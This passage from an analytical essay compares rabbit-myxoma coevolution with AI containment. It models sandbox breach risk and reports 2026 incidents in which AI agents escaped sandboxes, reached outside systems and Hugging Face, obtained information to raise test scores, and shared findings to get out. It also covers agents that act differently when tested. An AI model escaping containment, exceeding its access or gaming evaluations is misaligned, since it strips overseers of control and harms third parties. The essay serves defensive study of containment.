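*Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) disputes that this was a strict arms race. It puts the results of 37 Australian trials on a single scale and finds that resistance rose quickly for ten years, barely changed for another ten to fifteen, and then rose sharply again. The second rise coincided with the spread of European rabbit fleas, which the authorities began introducing in 1968 to carry the virus. Fleas infected young rabbits in winter, when cold made the disease more deadly.

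The steps are good evidence that something besides the virus and the rabbit affected the pace. They are weaker evidence against an arms race, since the rabbits and the virus still adapted to each other. Researchers also used stronger viruses in the later trials, which makes those trials harder to compare with the earlier ones. If Cooke and colleagues are right about the fleas, a contest that has settled can start again because of a change that neither side made. A containment team could face the same problem if, say, another department connected the team's sandbox to a new service.

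They also point out that nobody had measured the rabbits' resistance to myxomatosis for almost 30 years, so it is unknown whether the rabbits have responded to the newer viruses.

### Do parasites evolve to be mild?

Early biologists thought parasites must evolve to become harmless, since a parasite that kills its host also destroys what it lives on. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* calls this the avirulence hypothesis and notes that experiments never confirmed a universal trend. The South American forest rabbit was a textbook example of a host whose parasite had supposedly become harmless. An observer in Australia in 1960 could have thought the European rabbit was on the same path.

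The later history counts against that as a general law. The virus became milder while mildness helped it spread, then evolved new ways to harm rabbits. Experiments with fleas suggest why it might never become harmless. The best sources of infection were rabbits that died after several weeks with the disease, while those that recovered passed on little virus.

May and Anderson had already argued that a parasite could become harmless only if harming the host made no difference to how readily or for how long it spreads. But if harming the host benefits the parasite without any drawback, the parasite can become more harmful. *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution* describes a parasite whose virulence increased with no apparent loss in the number of spores it produced. A model without a trade-off between virulence and spore production predicted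 runaway virulence. It is hard to say how often either extreme occurs, and a review by Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, finds that theory and data are still poorly connected.

A settled contest can also harm a species that was never part of it. Myxoma virus had been in Europe's rabbits for more than 60 years when, in 2018, a strain that had acquired four extra genes began killing Iberian hares. *Enrichment and Reduction of Microsatellite Regions in the Myxoma Virus Genome* (Menéndez-Manjón, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) puts mortality in the first outbreak at over 50 per cent and reports that the strain was still present in samples from 2025.

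### A thousand rabbits and one sandbox

Suppose that each of 1,000 rabbits has a 0.001 chance of dying today. On average one dies and 999 live. Now suppose that one agent makes 1,000 attempts to get out of one sandbox, and that each has a breach probability of 0.001. The chance of at least one breach in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the breach probability per attempt. For 1,000 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

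| Attempts | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Although the breach rate is stable, the chance that at least one breach has already happened grows over time.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same breach probability and that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of another. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. An agent that learns from its failures will be more likely to cause a breach than the table shows, and a team that repairs weaknesses may lower the probability.

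A hidden flaw also breaks the assumption. Suppose that nine sandboxes in ten are perfectly secure and the tenth has a flaw that an agent finds in 1 per cent of attempts. The average breach probability per attempt is again 0.001, but a sandbox picked at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts. This helps a team with one sandbox more than a team that copies the same design many times, because if the design has the flaw, every copy has it.

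### How fast the risk has to fall

If the defence keeps improving, the breach probability may fall from one period to the next. Let p₁ be the chance of a breach in the first period, p₂ the chance in the second if there was none in the first, and so on. The chance of never having a breach is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If none of these probabilities is 1, the product stays above zero only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. A risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every period adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 per cent, so the sandbox has about a 98 per cent chance of never failing. But if the risk in period t is 1 per cent divided by t, the sum grows without limit, even though the risk shrinks towards zero.

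| Periods | Risk stays at 1% | Risk is 1% divided by t | Risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

In the middle column, a breach is certain eventually, but the chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 10³⁰ periods have passed. No team needs a sandbox to last that long, so the total risk over the time the agent is in use matters more than whether the infinite sum converges. A finite sum can also be large. A risk that starts at 30 per cent and halves every period still leads to a breach about half the time.

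The number of attempts matters as much as the risk of each. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts in the first month, each with a breach probability of 0.1 per cent. Every month the team halves that probability, but the number of attempts doubles, perhaps because more copies of the agent are running. The monthly risk then stays at just under 1 per cent, as in the first column, so a breach is eventually certain even though the team's records would show the sandbox getting twice as strong every month.

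These results hold without assuming independence, as long as each p is the chance of a breach given that none has happened yet. Teams usually have only separate estimates for each period. The sum of those estimates is still an upper limit on the chance of at least one breach, however the periods are connected. But an infinite sum makes a breach certain only if the periods are independent. In the example with the hidden flaw, the average risks add up to infinity, but nine in ten sandboxes never fail.

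### Breaches that the team can undo

Let r be the share of breaches that the team notices in time and fully reverses. The chance that an attempt causes irreversible harm is then

p × (1 − r)

If each attempt has a probability p of breaching containment, and each breach has a probability r of being reversed, then the chance of an irreversible breach per attempt is p × (1 − r). With p at 0.001 and r at 99 per cent, that is 1 in 100,000. Recovery reduces the chance of an irreversible breach in 1,000 attempts from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, but over 100,000 attempts the chance is again 63 per cent. A constant recovery rate therefore only delays an irreversible breach. To keep one from becoming almost certain eventually, p × (1 − r) would have to keep falling fast enough for its sum over all attempts to stay finite.

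The value of r depends on how quickly the team detects and recovers from a breach compared with how quickly the breach becomes irreversible. Suppose that detection and recovery take an hour on average and that a breach becomes irreversible after 99 hours on average, with both times varying at random. About 1 per cent of breaches will become irreversible before the team has dealt with them. If a faster agent cuts the 99 hours to 9.9, the figure rises to about 9 per cent, even though the team is as quick as before.

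The breaches that a team finds easiest to detect are also a poor guide to the rest. Say the team reverses 99 per cent of ordinary breaches but only half of a stealthy kind that makes up 5 per cent of the total. The share it fails to reverse is then

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.45 per cent

This is more than three times what a test with only ordinary breaches would suggest, and the rare stealthy kind causes most of it.

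The spread of myxoma virus in Europe shows that an irreversible breach may come with little warning. Earlier attempts to introduce the virus there had failed. In June 1952 a French landowner infected two wild rabbits to reduce the number on his estate. The virus spread through western Europe despite strenuous efforts to stop it, and killed an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of the wild rabbits in France and 99 per cent in Britain. The earlier failures were poor evidence of what the virus would do in conditions that suited it.

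### Why rabbits survived

Rabbits breed fast, and those that survived an outbreak had plenty of food because so many others had died. If 99 per cent of a population of 1,000 dies and the remaining ten triple every year, there are 810 after four years. The survivors also tended to be more resistant, and they passed that resistance on.

Some of the deaths from myxomatosis made less difference than they seemed to, because food was so short that many of the victims would not have lived to breed. Cooke and colleagues cite estimates from Lake Urana for 1968 to 1971, when about three quarters of the older juvenile rabbits caught the disease each year. Of those, 60 per cent recovered, so the disease killed about 30 per cent of all the older juveniles. In the same period, a fifth of the rabbits approaching adulthood recovered from the disease and then died, apparently from lack of food.

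In the early 1990s, Australia still had perhaps only 5 per cent as many rabbits as before 1950 in farming areas and 25 per cent in the drier rangelands. The species was in no danger of dying out there, but survival is a very low standard of safety.

A containment team lacks most of these advantages. If it has only one sandbox and the agent escapes permanently, the team has no surviving sandbox to copy. The rabbits became resistant because huge numbers of less resistant rabbits died, and the team cannot improve that way. It has to learn from breaches it can reverse and from attempts it stages itself.

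### Working back from an acceptable risk

A team can work out the breach rate it needs from the total risk it is willing to accept. To keep the chance of an irreversible breach below 1 per cent over a million attempts, the chance per attempt must be no more than about 1 in 100 million. Testing could hardly establish that directly, because n independent tests without a breach allow 95 per cent confidence only that the breach probability is below about 3/n. The team would need about 300 million tests without a breach.

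Being able to reverse breaches makes the target easier to meet and to check. If the team could reverse 99 per cent of breaches, the breach probability could be as high as 1 in a million and still meet the target. Three million tests without a breach would support that probability, and 300 staged breaches, all reversed, would support the 99 per cent. Both figures would hold only if the agent tries as hard in the tests as it does in use, and if the staged breaches are as hard to detect and undo as real ones.

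## Trace how an AI agent adapts to its containment

Three million tests without a breach are evidence of a low breach probability only for the agent that was tested. In 2026 the agents inside AI companies' sandboxes changed every few months, and some of them escaped. If the limits themselves made the agents better at getting past them, each stricter limit may help produce a stronger attacker. But developers may have made the agents better at everything, in which case defenders would have faced much the same attackers whatever limits they chose. An arms race requires reciprocal selection, so the limits must shape the agents; if the agents' capability rises regardless of the limits, the adaptation is one-sided.

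### The failures of 2026

In April, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos, one of its Claude models, had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Anthropic found out when a researcher received an email from the model, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

OpenAI's failures lasted longer. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) traces them to April, when agents in the company's training and testing systems began looking for a way onto the open internet. They found one by late May. An internal team noticed some of the activity at the time but did not act until 4 and 5 July. Its fix was incomplete, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

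They had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though the immediate harm was limited. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The models had been taking a cybersecurity test, and they obtained information that raised their scores. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

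The day before the disclosure, OpenAI had revealed that it shut down another internal deployment after a model left its sandbox. An employee told Booth that staff always tried to fix such gaps but could not anticipate everything a model might do. On 18 August the company announced tighter limits on its research systems and a pause in its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

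Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. That is about one in 47,000 runs, though Anthropic could count only the incidents it recognised. All three happened during tests with outside evaluators and involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. One result was a malicious software package in a public code library. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers into security and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training. Green also mentions an incident at Google, in which its Gemini model attacked some websites.

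On 20 September an OpenAI research agent gained limited internet access. This time the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it resumed training on 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that the pause was the company's second in three months and that it expects to pause again. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

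Nobody can calculate an overall breach rate from this record, because the companies largely chose what to disclose. California and New York require disclosure only when an incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or damage property by over $1 billion. The record shows that the defenders adapted. In May, OpenAI took more than a month to act on what its staff had seen, but in September its reviewers received the alarm in about 18 minutes. Evidence that the agents adapted to the defences is harder to find, because an agent can improve in several ways at once.

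### Five ways an agent can improve

| Route | What improves | Do the limits shape it? | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search within one task | The agent's choice of what to try next | Yes | Until the run ends, unless something preserves it |
| Training that rewards results | The model's habits | Yes, if crossing a limit earns reward | As long as developers use the model or build on it |
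| Sharing among agents | What each agent knows when it starts | Yes | As long as the shared record exists |
| Replacement by a more capable model | General ability | Very little | Permanently |
| Help from outsiders | Information and access | Only if the outsiders respond to the limits | It varies |

An agent that runs into a limit can try something else within seconds, and every failure narrows the search. The September agent failed in other attempts before it succeeded. But a sandbox usually stays the same throughout a run, so only the agent adapts during that time. An arms race can develop across many runs, as the team repairs each gap and later agents search the repaired sandbox for others.

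Training makes such discoveries last. If crossing a limit raises a model's score in reinforcement learning, the model will cross limits more often, even if nobody intended to reward that. If one attempt in 10,000 crosses a limit at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of crossing by 1.5, crossings make up 0.6 per cent of attempts after 10 rounds, 25 per cent after 20 and 95 per cent after 30.

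Adaptation through training is the route closest to natural selection. A limit that blocks every crossing also blocks the reward, so the behaviour doesn't spread. If the limit blocks only nine of ten ways across, training favours the one that still earns reward. If the team then blocks that one too and training continues, the two sides are in an arms race.

Penalties have the same weakness, because training can penalise only detected crossings. The reward in OpenAI's September run already penalised this kind of behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. The penalty may have been too weak or missed some forms of the behaviour, or training may have been too short. OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more measures to keep the model on its task, rather than restart the old one.

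Sharing matters most when getting out takes several steps. Suppose an agent needs three discoveries and has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one in any run. An agent working alone has to make all three in the same run, which happens about once in a million runs. If each agent can start from what earlier agents found, the three discoveries take about 300 runs on average. The same stepping-stone effect let viruses defeat two spacers when some bacteria carried only one. Green reports that OpenAI's agents shared their findings and divided up the work in the weeks before they reached Hugging Face. If a team measures the probability of a breach with isolated agents, its estimate may be far too low for agents that can leave anything behind for one another.

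Developers make each new model more capable because customers want better programmers and researchers, and they would do so even if no sandbox existed. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The limits on earlier models did not cause this increase in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Models may therefore become better at getting past limits as a by-product of ordinary training, even if no training run ever rewards a breach.

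Containment can still influence which models people keep. A company that rejects models that cross limits is selecting for models less inclined to cross them. But as long as the company also selects for ability, models will keep getting better at crossing limits, so defenders may face fewer attempts, each more likely to succeed.

Outsiders can help an agent deliberately, by giving it access or information, or unintentionally, by publishing details of a software flaw. People who want to free or steal a model will study its defences, so the defenders could be in an arms race with them even if the agent never adapts. Someone who publishes a flaw for other reasons isn't responding to the sandbox. Outsiders also helped the defenders in 2026. Hugging Face raised the first public alarm in July, and on 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's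 internal systems.

The failures of 2026 therefore seem to have had a mix of causes. Search and sharing adapted agents to particular limits, while replacement made them more capable regardless of those limits. The published record doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Tenfold a year

The best available measure of how quickly agents improve is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

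A team that reviews a barrier once a year will therefore face, just before each review, agents with ten times the time horizon of those it last tested. To see what that could mean, suppose that finding a way past the barrier would take a skilled person 270 hours, and that an agent's chance of success is

h/(h + t)

where h is its time horizon and t is the length of the task. The chance is 50 per cent when the two are equal, as the definition requires.

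| Time since the review | Growth in time horizon | Time horizon | Chance of getting past the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27 hours | 9% |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours | 15% |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours | 24% |
| 1 year | 10 | 270 hours | 50% |
| 2 years | 100 | 2,700 hours | 91% |

The barrier stays the same throughout the table. If the team takes three months to install a repair after the yearly review, the growth factor reaches 18 by then. To keep it below 2, the team would have to review and repair the barrier every three and a half months.

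The formula gives the chance of success for a single attempt, and repeated attempts may raise the overall chance less than one would expect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one model, tested on tasks close to its limit, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A barrier may likewise stop every attempt by one model and none by the next. A long record without breaches would then be weak evidence that the barrier could contain the model's successor.

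The growth rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A 10 per cent change either way would mean growth of between 8 and 13 times a year. The time horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

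Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally hard, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts more doubt on comparisons with early progress than on the current rate, since the best models passed that range some time ago.

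Growth on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that AI handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If the same gap applied to getting past limits but growth was equally fast, agents would reach each level about a year and a half later than the table shows. Naam also finds slower growth inside OpenAI, which would widen the gap. But an agent can usually check easily whether it has got past a limit, which makes the task more like METR's than like open-ended research.

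Growth could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put it at ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024, but expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, and AI companies' development of new models even shows signs of speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does part of the research. METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that no decisive evidence establishes the cause. If METR is right, agents are helping to build their replacements through work that their overseers permit.

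Even people who follow the field closely find it hard to plan a year ahead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later that already looked much too low, because the newest model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours (range 5 to 66), up from 5. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the prediction, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the prediction was right. A containment team that waits for a precise measurement before strengthening a barrier may act too late.

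### When both sides use the same models

Defenders can use the models too. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to look for weaknesses in its own containment. If this works, whatever makes models better at attacking also makes them better at finding gaps for defenders, and a tenfold rise in capability would not necessarily produce more breaches.

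The defenders, however, have to find every weakness that matters, while the agent needs only one that they missed. Suppose that a sandbox has 20 weaknesses and that testing has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average two remain, and the chance that none remains is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. If testing has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance that none remains rises to 82 per cent.

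Testing a sandbox with the same model it will contain helps, because the agent will tend to overlook whatever the tester overlooked. A sandbox that has survived a long search by one model is therefore probably fairly safe against that model, but it is less safe against the next one, which may find flaws the earlier model could not. The next model has to be in a sandbox while it is still in training, before anyone can use it as a tester. At METR's rate, a tester three months older than the agent has a little over half the agent's time horizon.

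OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls on governments to act during a temporary "defenders window", in which the best models can strengthen important systems before powerful attack capabilities become widespread. This makes sense against criminals who have only older models, but it doesn't help much inside an AI company, where the contained agent may be the most capable model in existence. Defenders there have other advantages, since they can read the sandbox's code, run thousands of tests without hiding them, and change the agent. Lehane also says that OpenAI aims to use each generation of AI to make the next one easier to control, but this is still only a goal.

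### A model of growing attack and defence

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) mathematically model a contest in which attack and defence capability both keep growing and each affects the other. The attackers are people using AI agents against the financial system, and the defender can invest in detection or prevention. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve, but the views are their own.

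Detection becomes less useful as the attacker improves, so the defender has to improve it for each new level of attack. Prevention lasts longer, though structural measures that only weaken an attack must be strengthened as fast as the attacker improves. Removing a dangerous capability from the system altogether works however capable the attacker becomes, because it leaves nothing for an attack to use.

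In a simplified example with invented numbers, attack capability A starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year. Detection catches a share D/(D + A) of attacks, where D is the monthly detection effort. To keep catching 90 per cent, D has to stay at nine times A, so it also has to grow tenfold a year. The harm an attack can do is A × e^(−S), where S is the structural protection built up so far. To keep that harm constant, the defender has to add ln 10, or about 2.3, to S every year.

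| Year | Attack capability | Detection effort needed each month | Structural protection to add that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 900 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 2.3 |

Detection effort and structural work are measured in different units, so only their trends are comparable. Detection effort has to rise tenfold every year, while structural work stays the same. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the faster AI agents advance, the more the defender has to rely on structural prevention, and that the attacker's advantage in causing the worst events grows over time.

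Part of this result follows directly from the monograph's assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, which amounts to setting the recovery rate for such breaches to zero. If that is true, monitoring cannot help, however fast or slowly the attacker grows. The assumption may hold for a payment that takes effect in milliseconds but not for an agent that needs hours to copy itself to another company's computers. In September, OpenAI's reviewers received the alarm about 18 minutes after the incident, which would be soon enough to help against such an agent.

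The model also treats removal as perfect. In practice, a team may believe that it has removed an agent's access to something when it has only made access difficult, as several teams discovered in 2026. The mathematics shows how valuable removal would be, but not how to tell whether a team has achieved it. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting them to real data as an open problem.

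Two of their other results apply more directly to containment. The first is that agents that share one underlying model also share its faults, so adding more of them doesn't spread the risk. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may share those faults too. The second is that connected organisations invest too little in prevention, because some of the benefit goes to others. The July breach harmed Hugging Face as well as OpenAI, so OpenAI's own losses understate what better containment would have been worth.

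### Where biology stops being a guide

Biology remains a good guide to training that rewards results. Reward acts on variation much as natural selection does, partial barriers favour whatever gets past them, and preserving partial successes makes later ones easier. OpenAI's staff, who saw signs of trouble for weeks and did nothing, also behaved like host birds that rarely meet a cuckoo. Unlike a bird, however, a company can decide in advance how it will respond.

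A model's foresight weakens the comparison with weevils most in testing. A weevil drills the same way whether or not a biologist is watching, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A time-shift test could then show the attackers getting weaker when they have only become more careful.

Copying lets a discovery spread among AI agents much faster than a mutation spreads through an insect population. If one insect in a million carries a mutation that gives it 10 per cent more offspring than the others, the mutation needs about 145 generations to reach half the population. A discovery by one agent can reach a million copies of that agent as soon as they all read the same file or run the same updated model. Repairs spread just as quickly, since a team can install one in every sandbox of the same design, but a repair comes too late if a breach has already become irreversible.

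Defenders can also interrupt the process by preventing discoveries from being copied. Insects that survive a toxin pass on their genes automatically, but an agent's discovery disappears at the end of the run unless a file, another agent or the training process preserves it. When OpenAI abandoned its September training run, it in effect discarded everything the model had learned in that run instead of building on it. That works only if nothing from the run gets into later models by another route.

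One company often trains the attacking agent, builds the sandbox and decides when the contest stops, an arrangement with no close parallel among enemies in the wild. Unlike a camellia, which cannot shorten the weevil's rostrum, the company can retrain its agent or withdraw it. But the company also makes money by producing more capable agents, whereas a camellia gains nothing from a better weevil. It therefore pays for both sides of the race, and competitors give it a reason to spend more on the attacker.

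The September pause shows how much ownership can change the pace. Training stopped for about six days, from 25 September to 1 October. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by about 4 per cent in six days, so the halt itself made very little difference unless the team used the time to remove weaknesses that would otherwise have remained. OpenAI did tighten its containment before it resumed training. Its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, then set out rules on monitoring and halting, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for written safety evidence before training continues. But one company's pause doesn't slow training at other companies, and OpenAI will be under pressure to catch up with them after a pause.

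## Judge proposals to isolate the agent

OpenAI used its September pause to tighten its containment. Whether tighter containment ends the arms race depends largely on how much software the agent can still reach. A more capable agent will find more flaws if it can reach a lot of software. Limiting it to very little may keep extra ability from helping it escape, but it also prevents the agent from doing much work.

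### An AI that only answers questions

Early boxing proposals imagined an AI far more intelligent than people and allowed it to do very little. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed an AI that only answers questions. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reviews this idea and its main weakness, which is that people read the answers and may act on them. A 2002 experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already suggested that such an AI could manipulate its keepers.

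Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out a stricter protocol and suggested, among other things, allowing only yes-or-no answers. Twenty such answers can pick out one of about a million possibilities, while a reply of 20 letters can convey as much as 94 yes-or-no answers. The restriction leaves much less room for manipulation, but it slows useful answers just as much. Someone who wanted the AI to design a drug might have to ask thousands of questions.

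Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol "might delay" harm, and thought that nobody should ever let the AI out. Even so, this box does well on most of the biological questions. It has one narrow opening, which doesn't get wider as the AI becomes more capable, and people can inspect everything that passes through. The AI could still get better at persuasion, but only slowly, because it would have so few words to use. The proposal would probably lead to the ending in which the defender reaches its optimum, provided that the owners accept so little output from the AI. Most owners have wanted more, and companies now sell agents that write and run programs, browse the web and work for hours unattended.

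### What the undecidability theorem covers

Alfonseca and colleagues are best known for a proof that containment is impossible in general. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its actions would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Their proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument then runs as follows:

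1. Take any program and input, and write a new program that runs the first one and then does something harmful.
2. The new program harms people only if the first one stops.
3. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program would do harm. Applied to the new program, it would also reveal whether the first one stops.
4. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

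Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a computer can run and that it can take at least one harmful action.

The theorem rules out a single checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it leaves open checking a particular program or using a checker that sometimes gives no answer. Suppose a team gives its checker one minute per program and blocks any program not cleared by then. This method will block many harmless programs, so it fails the definition of containment, but it need not let any harmful ones through. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical checker will have some error rate, however small, but they don't show that the errors must be dangerous.

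The proof also assumes isolation. In step 2, the first program must do no harm while it runs, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by treating it as cut off from the outside world. Their result is therefore about predicting harm and doesn't show whether a particular box can contain a program. It doesn't apply to escalation either, because neither side in the proof adapts. It is most relevant to a team that plans to test an AI in a box and then release it if the tests go well.

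### Ordinary sandboxes and virtual machines

Most agents run in much more permissive boxes. A container separates a program from others on the same computer, but they all share one kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones. gVisor, made by Google, puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel. Documentation from Anthropic compares these options for people who run its agents:

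| Technology | Strength of isolation | Loss of speed | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sandbox on the existing operating system | Good | Very low | Low |
| Container | Depends on the setup | Low | Medium |
| gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high | Medium |
| Virtual machine | Excellent if set up correctly | High | Medium to high |

People disagree about whether the failures of 2026 came from bad setups or from the technologies themselves. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, blames the setups, arguing that the breakouts exposed flaws in how companies run evaluations rather than rogue models. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. *How we contain Claude across products*, which the company published in May, reports that the standard hypervisors and sandboxes held, while the parts Anthropic built around them failed. Green adds that when OpenAI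 rebuilt its breached system in July, it left in place a flaw that had been public for weeks.

Schneier (2026) takes the opposite view in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoting the security firm Trail of Bits, which had tested GPT-5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine in August. The firm concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent" because its attack surface, the software an attacker can reach and search for flaws, is too large. Green's account also supports this view, since OpenAI's agents first got out through unreported flaws that better settings alone would not have removed.

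The two sides are partly describing different attackers. Anthropic trusts the standard parts because they have survived years of attack by skilled people. That record is good evidence about past attackers, but a time-shift test also needs later ones, and Trail of Bits supplied one. Its result applies to a virtual machine in its default configuration, which includes features a contained agent may not need. A stripped-down version might do better.

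A record of how one correctly configured sandbox held up against successive models would separate the two views. If setup was the whole problem, the breach rate should fall once the team corrects the settings and stay low when the next model arrives. If there is too much exposed software, the rate should rise again with each new model even if the settings don't change. No such record is public. The August test favours the second view for off-the-shelf virtual machines, though poor setups clearly made some of the incidents worse. A team also can't fix setup once and for all, because people keep making mistakes and a capable agent can look for all of them.

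Even a perfect sandbox limits only what an agent can reach. As the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) points out, a sandbox doesn't determine what the agent may do with that access. For example, an agent with access to a booking system might change the wrong person's booking. Separate sandboxes also don't always stop agents from influencing one another through a shared service, as Green warns in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

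Ordinary sandboxes are therefore likely to lead to escalation, in which the team has to keep fixing the flaws each new model finds. This would stop only if a sandbox had no flaws left.

### Can the flaws run out?

Phages sometimes lose to bacteria because no available mutation can overcome the latest resistance. An agent might get stuck in the same way if its sandbox contained a limited number of flaws and the team repaired them all. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the number of undiscovered flaws, U, in a piece of software:

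dU/dt = η − d − χ

Here η is the rate at which new flaws enter, d is the rate at which people find existing ones, and χ is the rate at which flaws disappear for other reasons, such as engineers deleting old code. The rate of discovery is proportional to U, so it slows as flaws become scarce. Discovery eventually empties the pool if η is zero, but otherwise there may always be more flaws to find.

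Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws and χ is zero. AI could raise the rate of discovery from 10 per cent of the remaining flaws per month to 50 per cent, both treated here as continuous rates.

| New flaws per month | Rate of discovery per month | Flaws left after 1 year | Flaws left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 301 | 2 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 10% | 441 | 202 |
| 20 | 50% | 42 | 40 |

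Finding flaws faster helps in both cases, but only the unchanging program runs out of them. The changing program settles at about 40 remaining flaws, which an agent may also be able to find.

The calculation treats all flaws as equally easy to find, which is its weakest point. In practice, people find the easy ones first, and a new model may find flaws that no earlier tool could.

Researchers debated this long before anyone used AI to find flaws, and *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reviews the debate. Eric Rescorla's study of two web servers found that people kept discovering flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggested that repairs might not make software much safer. Ozment and Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 releases over seven and a half years. Reports of flaws in its original code became significantly rarer, although half of those flaws had lasted at least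 2.6 years. Spring and Illari later argued from the theory of computation that undiscovered flaws are in practice unlimited, and *Vulnerability Abundance* adds a program constructed to have infinitely many. A program built to make that point is poor evidence about a small sandbox whose engineers are trying to keep flaws out. The OpenBSD study is more relevant to such a sandbox because it separated old code from new.

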